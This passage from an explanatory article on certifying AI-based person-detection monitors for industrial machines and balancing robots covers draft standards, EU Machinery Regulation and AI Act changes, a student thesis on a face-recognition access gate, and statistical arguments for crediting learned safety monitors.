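The scheme arguably moves the hard decision into the choice between Class II and Class III. Two assessors might disagree about whether the known methods suffice for a particular person detector, and the classes specify no failure rate that would resolve the disagreement. But the levels require a manufacturer to state whether anyone's safety depends on the AI, which sales brochures can leave vague.

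### Drafts for AI and for robots that balance

TR 5469 describes methods but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. According to BSI, a joint group from the AI and functional safety committees is preparing its successor, a series of technical specifications called TS 22440. Part 1 will set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, states that engineers are to use it with existing functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. Part 3 gives examples, and the comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

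Independence is harder to achieve in robots that have to balance. The truck's scanner can be independent of the AI because it can cut the power and brake without the AI's help. A two-legged robot without power falls over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. To bring the robot to a safe state, its monitor needs working motors, balance sensors and a balance controller. If the balance controller is at fault, the monitor may detect the danger correctly and still have no safe response. A separate, simpler controller that lowers the robot to the floor can reduce the problem, but both controllers will probably use the same legs.

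Existing standards leave a gap for robots that need active control to stay upright. BSI explains that ISO 3691-4 for driverless trucks excludes them, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482 for service robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO lists its planned standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, as a committee draft under consultation. It covers these robots, whether they move on legs, on wheels or by other means, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Like the standard for driverless trucks, it excludes freezers and dangerous loads such as molten metal. A second part will cover building the robots into working installations. DIN gives 9 January 2026 as the start of the project to adopt Part 1 as a European standard.

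### Third-party assessment in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, requires outside assessment of some machine-learning safety systems whether or not these standards are ready. Part A of its Annex I lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It also lists machinery with such systems built in, though the listing covers only those systems. Under Article 25, the manufacturer cannot assess these products alone, even by following a harmonised standard. A notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, must take part. It can examine the design of the product type, approve and monitor the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check each unit.

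The term "self-evolving" is open to dispute. It could cover only monitors that keep learning after delivery, or also those whose behaviour emerged from training, even if the manufacturer then froze it. A cautious manufacturer would ask a notified body early which reading applies. The classification also gives manufacturers a reason to keep a learned monitor outside the safety function, because an extra layer that isn't credited with reducing risk may not need the assessment.

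The AI Act would have applied its duties for high-risk AI directly to such machinery, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that only the few provisions named in Article 2(2) of the AI Act still apply directly to machinery.

The duties are to return through the Machinery Regulation. Article 3 of the amending regulation requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts. (In a delegated act, the Commission fills in details of a law, and Parliament or the member states can object.) These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy,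 and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

The purpose is to avoid overlapping assessments. In *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will not need separate assessments of the AI component under the AI Act and of the complete machine, but says the real effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until harmonised standards or common specifications on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity by using those adopted under the AI Act.

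The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, and the AI requirements may follow up to 18 months later. During that time, the existing safety requirements and third-party assessment still apply. Logs and monitoring after sale could eventually provide the operating hours needed for a statistical argument, but the transferred provisions do not set a failure rate for a learned monitor.

### What a certificate covers

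*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) shows where the difficulties begin in taking an AI safety function through the existing standards. It is a bachelor's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, done with the Swedish research institute RISE. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson built a camera system that determines who may enter a dangerous industrial area, following ISO 12100, ISO 13849-1 and ISO 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles.

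Admitting an unauthorised person is dangerous, while turning away an authorised worker is only a nuisance. The system admits a person if the neural network recognises an authorised face with at least 95% confidence. Its data set contained 1,500 images of three people and 300 images of backgrounds, objects and visual noise, which formed an "unknown" class. After the students trained the network for longer and averaged five runs, the best version reached 97.6% accuracy, and another fell to 86.45% when they cropped the images and removed the colour.

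An accuracy of 97.6% means one error in about 42 images. Only some of these errors would admit the wrong person, but the system can make ten recognition attempts a second, so a stranger who waits at the gate gets many chances. Each test had about 180 images, so even an error-free test could have shown only that the error rate was below 3/180, or one in 60.

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson acknowledge that images from the same data set may make the results too optimistic, and that the data lack visitors, children and contractors. They also note that two models with similar overall accuracy can differ considerably in how often they admit the wrong person. The work produced a conceptual prototype, not a certified product. The gate hardware was outside its scope, so the students could not have established a performance level for the whole function. They did complete the risk assessment,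 safety requirements, data requirements and assurance argument that certification would need.

For products on sale, the first thing to check is which part is certified. A conventional safety scanner is certified only to detect an object of a specified size within its field and switch off an output. If a truck combines such a scanner with a learned planner, the manufacturer can truthfully advertise certified person protection even though the planner is uncertified.

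Similarly, the supplier of an AI product might hold a certificate for the computer and its program libraries but not for the trained model, because the low-level code of a neural network can meet existing standards. In that case, a phrase such as "safety-certified AI platform" is the company's claim about the platform, and a buyer should not assume it covers the detection of people. The certificate should name the safety function, the level achieved, the standard, the software version and the conditions of use. If it doesn't name a detection function, it doesn't support shortening the protective field.

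### Whether learned monitors should earn credit

Some engineers would use learned monitors only at level C, as an extra layer in front of the full protective field, with no safety credit. Nobody would then have to demonstrate 3 million hours. Updates would still need checks for dangerous side effects, such as a sudden stop that throws a pallet, but no new proof of the detection rate. An unknown common cause of failure would also do less damage, because the scanner remains.

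Refusing all credit also carries risks, because the long field still causes many needless stops and people may still be tempted to tamper with it.

Others would grant credit on statistical evidence. Bensalem and colleagues propose to analyse and test the complete system first, and then examine the learned component in detail. A bound on the component's error rate would then give a bound for the whole machine. This is a research programme, and they have not yet shown it on a finished product.

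For the truck with the shortened field, the first step might show that once in 1,000 hours a worker keeps walking towards the truck and only the monitor can protect her. To keep collisions below one in a million hours, the monitor may fail in at most one such encounter in 1,000. The second step requires about 3,000 encounters without a miss. Waiting for these to happen in the warehouse would take 3 million hours, the same as before. Staging them with dummies, at one every five minutes, would take 250 hours.

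Staging encounters makes it practical to run enough trials for the statistics, but it replaces the real distribution of encounters with one that the testers chose. Testers can include poor light, dirty lenses and unusual clothing, and then compare the results with recordings from the warehouse. Defenders of staged tests can point out that analysts credit a human supervisor with a tenfold reduction in risk by convention, usually without testing the supervisor on 29 real dangers. A monitor that has passed a staged test has better evidence behind it than an untested supervisor does.

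That argument is persuasive for a tenfold credit if the manufacturer freezes the tested version and shows that it is independent of the planner, but it doesn't justify performance level d. A thousand trucks with the same monitor will also all make the same mistake, whereas lapses vary from one supervisor to another. If every dummy in the 3,000 staged encounters wore a yellow vest, the monitor could get a perfect result and still miss people in orange.
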